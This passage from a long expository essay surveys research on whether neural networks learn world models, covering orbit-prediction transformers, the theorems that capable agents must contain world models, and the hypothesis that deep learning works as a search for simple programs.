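where h comes from a chosen set of functions and E is the average over tasks. Vafa and colleagues compute the same quantity for an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state. They group pairs of inputs by the oracle's value and compare the network's average in each group. A network that generalizes by the true state would match the oracle throughout. In the orbit experiment, h leaves its input unchanged and the loss is the squared difference, so the comparison is simply about how close two predictions are.

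Transformers and four kinds of recurrent or similar networks all learned to make only legal moves on the line of five positions. On the probe, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, while the best recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high on short lines and fell as positions were added. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. All the networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves.

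### Good orbits and bad forces

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The network received the positions of all the bodies at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On new systems, its R², a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions, was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets stay where they are.

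In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine where they go next. Vafa and colleagues used these quantities as the state and fine-tuned the network on 100 tasks whose answers were linear functions of that state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

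They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of gravity between a planet and its star, using about 10,000 systems with one planet each. The training data included two true values from every test orbit. They then ran an automated search for a formula that fits the network's predictions, using five random samples of 1,000 that the paper calls galaxies. In the table, m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them.

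| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The same search returned Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to an oracle that copies the forces of the most similar known states. They conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the samples were random draws from one network's predictions, so the network can hardly have used a separate law for each. More likely, no short formula fits the predictions well, and the search fitted different noise each time. Either way, the fine-tuned network did not compute forces by Newton's law.

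Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did a smaller version of the task. They received an orbit and ten true force values, without being told that the values were forces, and their predictions of the remaining values were mostly poor.

### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how the network was built and trained, starting with its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the network represents neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones, so it has to learn the geometry of space from examples. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the published network's token representations with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

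In experiments with simple waves, the error of this learned map, measured as 1 − R², was close to

0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of intervals and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer intervals helps, as does giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers, but these worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues trace this to small errors that build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into its star or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from such errors. With this change, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of data tested.

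The resulting network still had no precise representation of force. Liu and colleagues suspected that it could see too much of the past. If the time step Δt is short, Newtonian mechanics needs only the last two positions to determine the next one:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and gravity determines the acceleration. They therefore varied the number of past positions available to the network, and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities in its activations. One set was the strength and components of the force. The other described the ellipse: the lengths of its axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. The table shows the approximate R² in the layer where each probe worked best.

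| Positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the shift from force to ellipse was gradual. The network with the longer context predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting for predictive accuracy would therefore have favored the network with the poorer representation of force.

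These results show what can be read from the networks, but Liu and colleagues did not alter the force or the ellipse inside them to see whether the predictions changed. The evidence for the Newtonian network is also limited because rearranging the formula above gives the acceleration directly from three positions. A network that sees two positions and accurately predicts the third would almost inevitably make the components of the force readable in its later layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria for a world model exclude information that follows so directly from the required output. The ellipse is less open to this objection because it describes the whole orbit. All stars in this dataset had the same mass, so neither network had to infer it.

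Other design choices have similar effects. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks trained on random walks through Manhattan, and could read the street connections with 95 per cent accuracy when the network had this addition and 82 per cent when it did not. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) reports that an object's stiffness became readable from a network's activations if the network had to predict touch, but not if it only received touch as an input. However, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) concludes that current training objectives for world models still fail to produce faithful models of how an environment changes.

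### Does fine-tuning measure what a network contains?

The inductive bias probe fine-tunes the network it is meant to test. If a network represented force but lost that representation during fine-tuning, the probe would give a misleading result. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on a replication of the orbit experiment. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear readout for force. On systems outside the range of the training data, the readout's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear readout from the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had mainly changed the deeper layers, where information about speed and distance became harder to find.

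The opposite error also occurred. In simulations of exploding stars, a network predicted poorly and a linear readout found almost no information about energy. After fine-tuning, its energy predictions correlated with the true values at 0.71, so fine-tuning taught it something that was not readable before.

Internò and colleagues partly blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This may explain the poor force predictions for our own solar system, but the test that produced the five strange formulas used stars of different masses. Internò and colleagues' own readout did not yield Newton's law either. Its best formula combined a 1/r² term that was not multiplied by the masses with an unexplained combination of sines. The planet's mass has almost no effect on these orbits, so no network could infer it from them, but the star's mass does affect them. Because force is closely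 tied to the next position, a good readout is also weaker evidence of a law than the correlation suggests.

Vafa and colleagues' Othello results give another reason for doubt. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the probe, at least as well as one trained on Othello moves. But when the researchers then trained both to identify which colour has more discs on the board, the one pretrained on moves reached 95.6 per cent accuracy and the other 75.4 per cent. Training on moves had evidently provided useful information about the board that the probe did not detect. Vafa and colleagues support the probe by citing a correlation between probe scores and success on such tasks, but they report it without its sign. Their published scores give a negative correlation for all three tasks they tried, so networks with better probe scores tended to do worse.

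The objection is therefore largely right if the probe is supposed to show what a network contains. But Vafa and colleagues define their target as the way a network learns new tasks, which matters to anyone who wants to adapt it. They also have a good reason not to rely on readouts, which can't show whether the network uses the information. A linear readout can also miss information that the network does use. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, air resistance was hard to read from the activations, although the networks' forecasts depended on it.

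Interventions avoid both problems because they don't change the weights and they test whether the network uses what it represents. They settled that question for the random-walk taxi network, at least for the taxi's position. None of the three orbit studies includes a comparable experiment, such as changing the represented force and checking whether the predicted path bends accordingly.

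## Theorems that capable agents must have a model of the world

The taxi and orbit experiments each tested a few particular networks. Another approach is to prove that every sufficiently capable agent must have a world model, whatever its design or training. An *agent* here is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, and its *policy* is the rule that determines its action in each situation.

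The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often take to mean that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. But as Richens and Everitt point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), the theorem shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state also meets this condition. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can keep observing the world instead. Two newer theorems, both from Google DeepMind, give more precise conditions under which an agent does need a model.

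### Adapting to a changed environment

The theorem of Richens and Everitt is about agents that still perform well when their environment changes. It treats the environment as a causal model whose variables depend on one another with certain probabilities. The agent may observe some of these variables. It then makes one decision, and a *utility function* gives the result a score. *Regret* measures how far the agent falls short:

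regret = expected score of the best policy − expected score of the agent's policy.

A *shift* is an intervention that changes a variable by a fixed rule, regardless of the other variables. It might set the variable to a constant, add a number to it or turn yes into no. A mixed shift applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent is told which shift has occurred but can't train in the changed environment.

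If an agent has no regret under any of these shifts, an observer who knows the utility function can work out a causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers every variable that influences utility, including variables the agent never sees. If the agent has a little regret, the observer gets an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can calculate a policy with low regret.

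The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model includes every common cause of its variables, and each variable has a finite number of possible values.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the score. Labelling an image meets this condition, but steering a robot usually does not.
- No single policy is best for every possible state of the environment.
- The environment contains no exact coincidences that hide a cause. For example, a variable might change how much another one varies but not its average, while only the average matters for the best decision.

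Richens and Everitt expect that the second assumption only simplifies the proof. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, reaches the same result "even under mediation", meaning when decisions do affect the environment.

An example with two variables shows how the proof works. An agent gets one point for correctly guessing whether a lawn is wet, but can see neither the lawn nor the sprinkler. The lawn is wet with probability 0.8 if the sprinkler is on and 0.3 if it is off. An observer doesn't know these probabilities and sees only the agent's guesses.

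1. The observer turns the sprinkler on, and the agent guesses "wet".
2. The observer keeps the sprinkler on but introduces a mixed shift. With probability q nothing else happens, and otherwise somebody dries the lawn. The lawn is now wet with probability 0.8q.
3. The observer lowers q from 1 until the agent changes its guess to "dry". This happens when 0.8q falls below one half, at q = 0.625. The observer can then calculate the unknown probability as 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.
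4. The observer turns the sprinkler off, and the agent guesses "dry". This time the alternative is that somebody waters the lawn by hand. The agent changes its guess at q ≈ 0.714, so the lawn is dry with probability 0.7 and wet with probability 0.3.

Because the two probabilities differ, the sprinkler must affect the lawn. If the score also depended on the sprinkler, the observer could use the same method to check whether the lawn affects the sprinkler. The general proof starts with the variables that affect the score directly and works back along each chain of causes. Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, and could recover the causal models from the agents' decisions.

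The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Suppose an agent has learned only from records of whether the sprinkler was on and whether the lawn was wet. Without further assumptions, these records aren't enough to determine which affects which, so no training method could ensure that the agent copes with every shift.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. Their environment has a finite number of states. In state s, action a leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Its goals can have several steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and can offer alternatives. The *depth* of a goal is the number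 of steps in it, or in its longest alternative if it has more than one. They define a world model as a table of approximate values of P, which can be used to predict what each action would do. Othello-GPT's internal board contains less information because it represents only the current state.

Suppose the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal of depth up to n. An observer can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the agent's choices, and its error is limited by

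|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.35 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.12 at depth 41 and 0.012 at depth 4,001. An agent that achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on very deep goals must have precise information about its environment, even if it usually fails.

To see how the observer gets the estimate, imagine a robot that gets through a heavy door with probability 0.35 each time it pushes. The observer picks a number k and gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. The robot must either raise its left arm and then get through at most k times in 20 tries, or raise its right arm and then get through more than k times in 20 tries. Raising an arm only signals which alternative the robot has chosen. The robot can always get back to the door eventually, so after it chooses, its success depends only on luck. The table shows the best possible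 chance of success for each alternative.

| k | Left arm: at most k | Right arm: more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | right |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.58 | right |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | left |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | left |

The observer increases k step by step and notes only which arm the robot would raise. An optimal robot first chooses the left arm at k = 7. The observer subtracts one half from 7 and divides by the 20 attempts, which gives 6.5/20 = 0.325.

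A robot with δ = 0.2 has to switch at the same point, because at k = 6 the left arm offers a chance of at most 0.42, which is less than 80 per cent of 0.58. At k = 7 the right arm's chance is too low for the same reason. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.275 and 0.375. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state produces the whole table of probabilities.

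### Experiments and short-sighted agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of this algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
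| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The estimates were still fairly accurate because the agents did well on average.

Increasing the goal depth beyond 50 hardly reduced the error. The best-trained agents had seen each combination of state and action about 100 times on average. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates. The researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit table of probabilities and plan with it. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model from choices alone, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would develop one.

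A companion theorem covers short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, an observer can't use its choices to narrow the range of any transition probability. To choose between pushing and pulling a door, a robot needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The goals with 20 attempts are more demanding because the robot has to compare the probability of one outcome with a number.

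### Random agents, hidden states and single goals

Both theorems assume reliable performance on every shift or goal, and the 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent fully observes its environment and never acts at random. Three papers from 2026 relax these assumptions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose at random. The result then requires δ to be below one half. Otherwise, an agent could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin and still achieve at least half the best success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. The estimates also become less precise. For the door and δ = 0.2, a random agent could begin to favour the left arm anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8.

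Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between getting through the door several times in a row and failing several times in a row. With these goals, the error for an optimal deterministic agent shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original bound.

Cifuentes also proves that the result for random agents still holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look the same. The goals have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually try the door 20 times. It needs knowledge only for its first choice. But the goals refer to the true states, so the robot could achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that can't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might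 also make the theorem false.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses goals about observations and reaches a different conclusion. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so good performance doesn't generally reveal the hidden transition probabilities. But the agent does need a memory that distinguishes past experiences with different implications for the future. If the agent treats two such experiences alike, it will make the same bets after both and do badly after at least one.

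For fully visible environments, Nayebi replaces the guarantee for every goal with a limit on average regret, which fits the experiments better. This also limits the average error of the recovered probabilities. But part of the limit on error is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, because an agent can do well on average while failing on every goal that involves a particular transition.

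Agents with only one goal need far less information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that collects rewards in an environment with n states and m actions. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This is because there are mⁿ possible policies, and swapping the effects of actions shows that each is optimal in an equal share of environments.

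For 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. Writing down one of five actions for each of 20 states also takes about 46 bits, so no such policy could reveal more. An agent trained for a single task can therefore be optimal with only a small part of a world model.

### Causal relations that stay hidden

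Transition probabilities describe what would happen if the agent took a certain action. They are causal in this sense if choosing an action works like an intervention. But they leave out other causal relations that the 2024 theorem covers.

Suppose the state of a garden consists of the sprinkler and the lawn, and both can change within a single time step. The transition table contains the probability that the sprinkler will be on and the lawn wet after each action. The table could be the same whether the sprinkler wets the lawn or the wet lawn turns on the sprinkler. An agent can plan for any goal with this table, and needs to know which one causes the other only if somebody starts watering the lawn by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals.

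There are also counterfactual questions that can't be answered even with perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities, as Nayebi proves. For example, treatments A and B may each cure half of all patients. In one world, the same patients would recover with either treatment, while in another, a separate coin toss decides the outcome for each treatment. The transition probabilities are the same in both worlds. But if A fails, B would never have worked in the first world, and would have worked half the time in the second.

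Rare events may also be missing. If the robot gets through the door only once in 100 attempts, it has a 0.82 probability of failing all 20 attempts. An optimal robot would therefore choose "at most 0", as it would if the door were locked. The agent must know about rare transitions only if it can handle goals deep enough for them to matter. This seriously limits the use of a recovered model to check for rare accidents.

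### How far real systems meet the assumptions

No known system meets these conditions in a realistic environment. The 2024 theorem requires good decisions after every intervention on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer interventions to reveal some causal knowledge, but they don't say how much. The 2025 theorem requires a complete list of states and an agent that accepts long, artificial goals. A language model can accept such goals as text, but nobody can list the states of the world it acts in or calculate the best possible success rate, so nobody can measure δ.

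The algorithm also scales badly because it examines every pair of states for every action. On the Manhattan street map, that would mean about 21 million pairs of intersections. A practical version would have to skip almost all of them.

The networks that predicted orbits without computing Newton's force don't contradict the theorems. Their task was to continue undisturbed orbits, which didn't require them to steer a planet or allow for a push. Earlier work often asked whether a network that predicts well must have a world model. The theorems suggest that the answer depends on which tasks the system can do, and as Nayebi notes, no such theorem can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

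### Recoverable from behaviour, represented inside

Even if an agent met all the assumptions, interpretability researchers would still have to find out where its world model is, what form it takes and whether the agent uses it, because the theorems don't establish any of these.

In the door example, a robot might store an estimate of 0.35 and use it to calculate which alternative is better. Another robot might have a separate rule for each value of k, such as "at k = 6, raise the right arm". The observer would get 0.325 from both. The second robot's rules determine the probability, but only the observer computes it, using the robot's choices. The word "contain" in the theorem covers both robots.

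Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. They also argue that the model must be in the network's activations, since the activations determine the policy. This is true of the activations for all goals taken together, but the activations for a single goal need only determine the next action. A researcher who examined the second robot while it considered k = 6 might find only that one rule about the door.

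A sufficiently flexible alignment map can match a network to almost any algorithm for its task, and Geiger and colleagues warn that loose limits on such maps can lead to too many claims about what a system represents. The theorems set no limit at all on how an observer may derive the model from the agent's choices. They are still not trivial, because the recovered probabilities must match the real environment, but they establish only what information the agent has. Nayebi also shows that certain agents with almost no regret must draw the same distinctions, but this result too holds only up to a reversible re-description of their internal states.

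Richens and colleagues see an advantage in ignoring the network's internals. Their algorithm works even if the weights are secret, and it doesn't train a probe that might itself contain part of the world model. They also object to interventions on networks such as Othello-GPT. If researchers assume that an agent will respond sensibly when they edit its internal state, they have in effect already assumed that it has a causal world model. But the Othello researchers didn't assume a sensible response, and their experiment could have failed to produce one.

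Researchers could combine the two methods, first using the algorithm to show that an agent has information about the door and then searching its activations for an estimate of the probability. If they find one and raise it from 0.35 to 0.6, a robot that uses the estimate should switch arms at k = 12 instead of k = 7. A robot with a separate rule for each k has no single number that would change all its choices in this way.

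## The hypothesis that training searches for simple programs

Theorems about capable agents don't show how a trained network computes its answers, and each case study shows this for only a few networks. Some researchers think that neural networks in general succeed because training searches for simple programs that explain the data. Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026) gives the fullest statement of this hypothesis. Furman doesn't claim to have invented it, and says it is common among researchers at leading AI companies, though few have written it down in full.

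### Solomonoff induction

The model for this kind of learning is a theory that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0101010101 and has to predict the next one. Infinitely many programs print these ten digits and then continue in different ways. Solomonoff induction discards every program that contradicts the data and gives each of the others a weight of

2^(−length in bits).

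A program that repeats "01" forever might take 20 bits, and one that prints "01" five times and then only 1s might take 25. The shorter program gets 2⁵ = 32 times as much weight. If these were the only two programs, the learner would expect the next digit to be 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97 per cent.

On any sequence, the total error of Solomonoff induction exceeds that of any rival method a computer can run by at most a fixed amount, which depends on how complex the rival is. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and even approximate versions take exponentially long. Furman hypothesizes that training a neural network achieves something similar with a practical amount of computation.

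### What counts as a program

Furman uses "program" to mean a combination of simple pieces that each take in only a few inputs. Without this limit, a single piece could be a lookup table for the whole problem. For example, a table that determines whether the number of 1s among 100 bits is odd would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries. A tree of 99 XOR gates can do the same job, and each gate needs a table of only four entries. The pieces can also pass on continuous values, so the waves in the modular addition networks can be part of a program in this sense.

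Furman compares a network to a type of chip that contains a grid of generic logic parts, which an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The architecture is the grid and the weights are the configuration. The claim is that training finds a configuration much simpler than the most complex ones the grid allows.

A large collection of heuristics could also consist of small pieces with few inputs, which is why some people hold that trained networks contain only heuristics. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on the program being simple, meaning that it reuses a piece wherever it applies instead of having a separate one for every case.

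### Four arguments and their rivals

Furman starts with networks whose algorithms researchers have recovered. Besides modular addition, the main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues studied in 2020. Its car detector combines the outputs of neurons that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies, which build on detectors for shapes and edges. The same edge detectors also help recognize faces and buildings. Such cases show that training can find programs, but Furman acknowledges that they could be exceptions. Researchers tend to choose tasks that have short exact solutions, so these cases are compatible with the view that networks mostly fit statistical regularities. Even with small networks, Huang and colleagues' attempts at decompilation succeeded on only 17 of 28 tasks.

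The next argument is about size. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, but it may need an absurd number of neurons. In 1989, Ronald DeVore and colleagues proved that for a broad class of methods, the number of parameters needed to approximate every function of a given smoothness grows at least as fast as

ε^(−d/r),

where ε is the permitted error, d the number of inputs and r the smoothness. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, ten inputs require on the order of 10⁵ parameters and 100 inputs require 10⁵⁰. A photograph can have a million inputs, yet networks of practical size recognize what it shows. The functions they learn must therefore have some special structure.

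Furman argues that a problem has this structure when it can be broken into steps. A network of moderate size can reproduce any Boolean circuit of moderate size. Mathematicians have also constructed functions that deep networks can compute compactly but shallow ones can't, and these functions typically build up their result step by step. But other kinds of structure would also help. The formula depends only on the ratio d/r, so 100 inputs are no worse than ten if the function is ten times as smooth. The same is true if the 100 inputs vary in only ten independent ways. Furman concedes that the theorem doesn't single out step-by-step structure. Even if a compact step-by-step network exists, training may not find it.

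The third argument concerns networks that generalize even though they could have memorized their training data. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained the same image classifier once on correct labels and once on random ones. It learned both sets almost perfectly, but it classified new images well only after training on the correct labels. Furman's explanation is that training found a short program for the correct labels but couldn't for the random ones, because none exists.

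But Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, point out that kernel methods can also memorize random labels and still generalize well from real ones. These methods predict the label of a new example from its similarity to the training examples. In a reply to a comment, Furman lists kernel methods among the techniques that are not program synthesis. If so, generalizing despite the capacity to memorize is not unique to methods that search for programs.

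Finally, separately trained networks often arrive at similar representations. A linear map can often translate one image network's activations into another's, even if their architectures differ. Furman suggests that the networks have found the same few effective programs. But networks that see similar data could also pick up the same statistical patterns without processing them in the same way. For example, Llama3.1-8b arranges the months in a circle but does its calendar arithmetic in another form. This argument provides less evidence about algorithms than the other three.

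### Messy networks and a microprocessor

Most networks look far messier than the modular addition network. Furman responds by citing a 2017 study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who examined the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran early video games, as if it were a brain. They recorded the activity of its transistors and disabled individual ones to see which games still worked. These neuroscience methods did not reveal how the chip works, although it certainly runs programs. One transistor may help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound, because the concepts in a game's software don't correspond to single transistors. Likewise, a network's program may not correspond to single neurons.

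This is a good reason not to conclude from messy results that there is no program. But we know the chip runs programs because people designed it to, and we don't know that about networks. A tangle of unrelated heuristics would also look messy. If clean results support the hypothesis and messy ones never count against it, we can't test it by looking inside networks.

Decompilation failures could count against the hypothesis, though. If a method works on many networks but fails on others that solve their tasks equally well, the failures are evidence that those networks have no short program. Three of Huang and colleagues' networks came close to meeting this condition. Evidence that networks handle the same operation by separate mechanisms in different contexts would also count against the hypothesis. The most direct test would compare an ordinarily trained network with another that gives identical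 outputs by a simpler mechanism.

### Why simple functions come first

Researchers have stronger evidence for a related claim, that networks favour simple *functions*. A function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, however the network computes it. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found this *simplicity bias* in untrained networks with random weights in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018).

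Mingard and colleagues tested whether the bias explains generalization. Their networks had seven binary inputs and one binary output, which gives 128 possible input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity K by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. A function that always outputs 0 has a very low K, while a function with random outputs usually has a high K because its list can hardly be shortened.

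The probability that random weights produce a given function fell roughly in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, which cancels this decline, so random weights are about as likely to produce some function of complexity 20 as some function of complexity 100. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 would together be 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely as those of complexity 20.

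Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks with the normal bias and networks with the weakened bias on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those 64 answers, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. When the target function was simple, the networks with the normal bias generalized much better than the others, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. They found a similar pattern on handwritten digits and small photographs.

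The complexity of the functions that trained networks learned could be predicted from how likely random weights were to produce each function and how well that function fit the data. This calculation ignores the details of training, so the bias toward simple functions seems to come mainly from how weights translate into functions.

These experiments support the idea that networks are biased toward simple explanations, but they don't show that the networks compute them with simple programs, because K measures the outputs and not the mechanism. Mingard and colleagues found the same bias in kernel methods and in a mathematical idealization of infinitely wide networks. They present it as explaining why such systems generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others. They expect the features that networks learn in training to help explain why networks beat other methods on large datasets,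 which leaves room for Furman's hypothesis.

A preference for simplicity can also lead to the wrong solution. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that a simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut that relies on superficial features of the training data. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, "green background" is a much simpler rule than any description of a cow.

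### From simple functions to simple programs

One commenter on Furman's essay argued that the hypothesis should be about functions rather than programs, because a lookup table and the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition generalize equally well if they give the same answers. Furman replied that training makes small changes to a particular set of weights. Two networks with the same outputs can respond differently to the next training step, so their mechanisms affect what they can learn later. Furman therefore places an "effective program" between the weights and the function.

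Nobody has a precise definition of this effective program. Weights vary continuously, so we could gradually turn a network that runs one program into one that runs another, with no obvious point at which the program changes. Furman hopes to solve this problem with *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. It studies models in which some changes to the weights don't change the output. For instance, if a neuron never activates, its outgoing weights don't matter, and the network is in effect smaller than it looks.

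The theory measures this slack with a number λ, the *local learning coefficient*. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A smaller λ means the weights can be set less precisely. For example, if a model has only one weight, w, and its loss is w², the loss stays below 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, w can range from −0.1 to 0.1, and λ is 1/4.

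Watanabe's main result is about a *Bayesian* learner, which considers all possible weights at once and favours those that fit the data. After n training examples, the probability it gives to the region around a solution is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ),

where L is the average loss per example at the solution. Suppose two solutions fit equally well, but λ is 1 lower for one of them. After 1,024 examples, the learner considers that solution 1,024 times as probable. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, Solomonoff induction would show the same preference for a program that is ten bits shorter. The learner thus has a preference that resembles one for short programs, although nobody built it in.

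The resemblance does not yet prove the hypothesis. Furman warns against inferring a preference for simplicity directly from a preference for low λ, and nobody has shown that a low λ corresponds to a program that is short because it reuses pieces. Ordinary training also uses *gradient descent* rather than Bayesian inference. Gradient descent starts from one setting of the weights and improves it in small steps.

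Gradient descent can fail to find very simple programs. Suppose a network must learn to tell whether an odd number of k particular bits are 1, without being told which of its 100 input bits matter. According to another commenter, the number of steps this takes grows roughly as 100^k. Learning would take about a million steps for three bits and about 10²⁰ for ten, although nine XOR gates can compute the answer for ten. Furman gives another example, pseudorandom functions, which are short programs whose outputs look random. Cryptography relies on the assumption that no fast method can learn them, so gradient descent shouldn't be able to either, though a Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power could.

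Furman accepts that training must therefore differ from Solomonoff induction, and guesses that a Bayesian account might provide 80 per cent of the explanation. The rest may depend on the route training takes. Gradient descent can find a program easily only if partial versions of it already reduce the error, and what a network learns early affects what it can learn later.

Commenters raised two further difficulties. Simplicity depends on the language used to describe something, since we could always invent a language with a one-word command for a complicated function. Architecture and adding altered copies of the training examples also matter in practice, so a universal preference for simplicity can't be all that networks need. A researcher with a doctorate from a program synthesis group thought the main claim was almost obvious, but expected networks to find "a simple-ish solution but not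 the simplest", with many fragile connections between parts.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if the network uses several mechanisms where one would do, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. They compare it to badly written software, full of copied code and special cases.

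Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, while an evolutionary algorithm varied the weights and occasionally added neurons. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers, then trained a copy from random weights by gradient descent to draw the same picture, and the result looks identical to the original.

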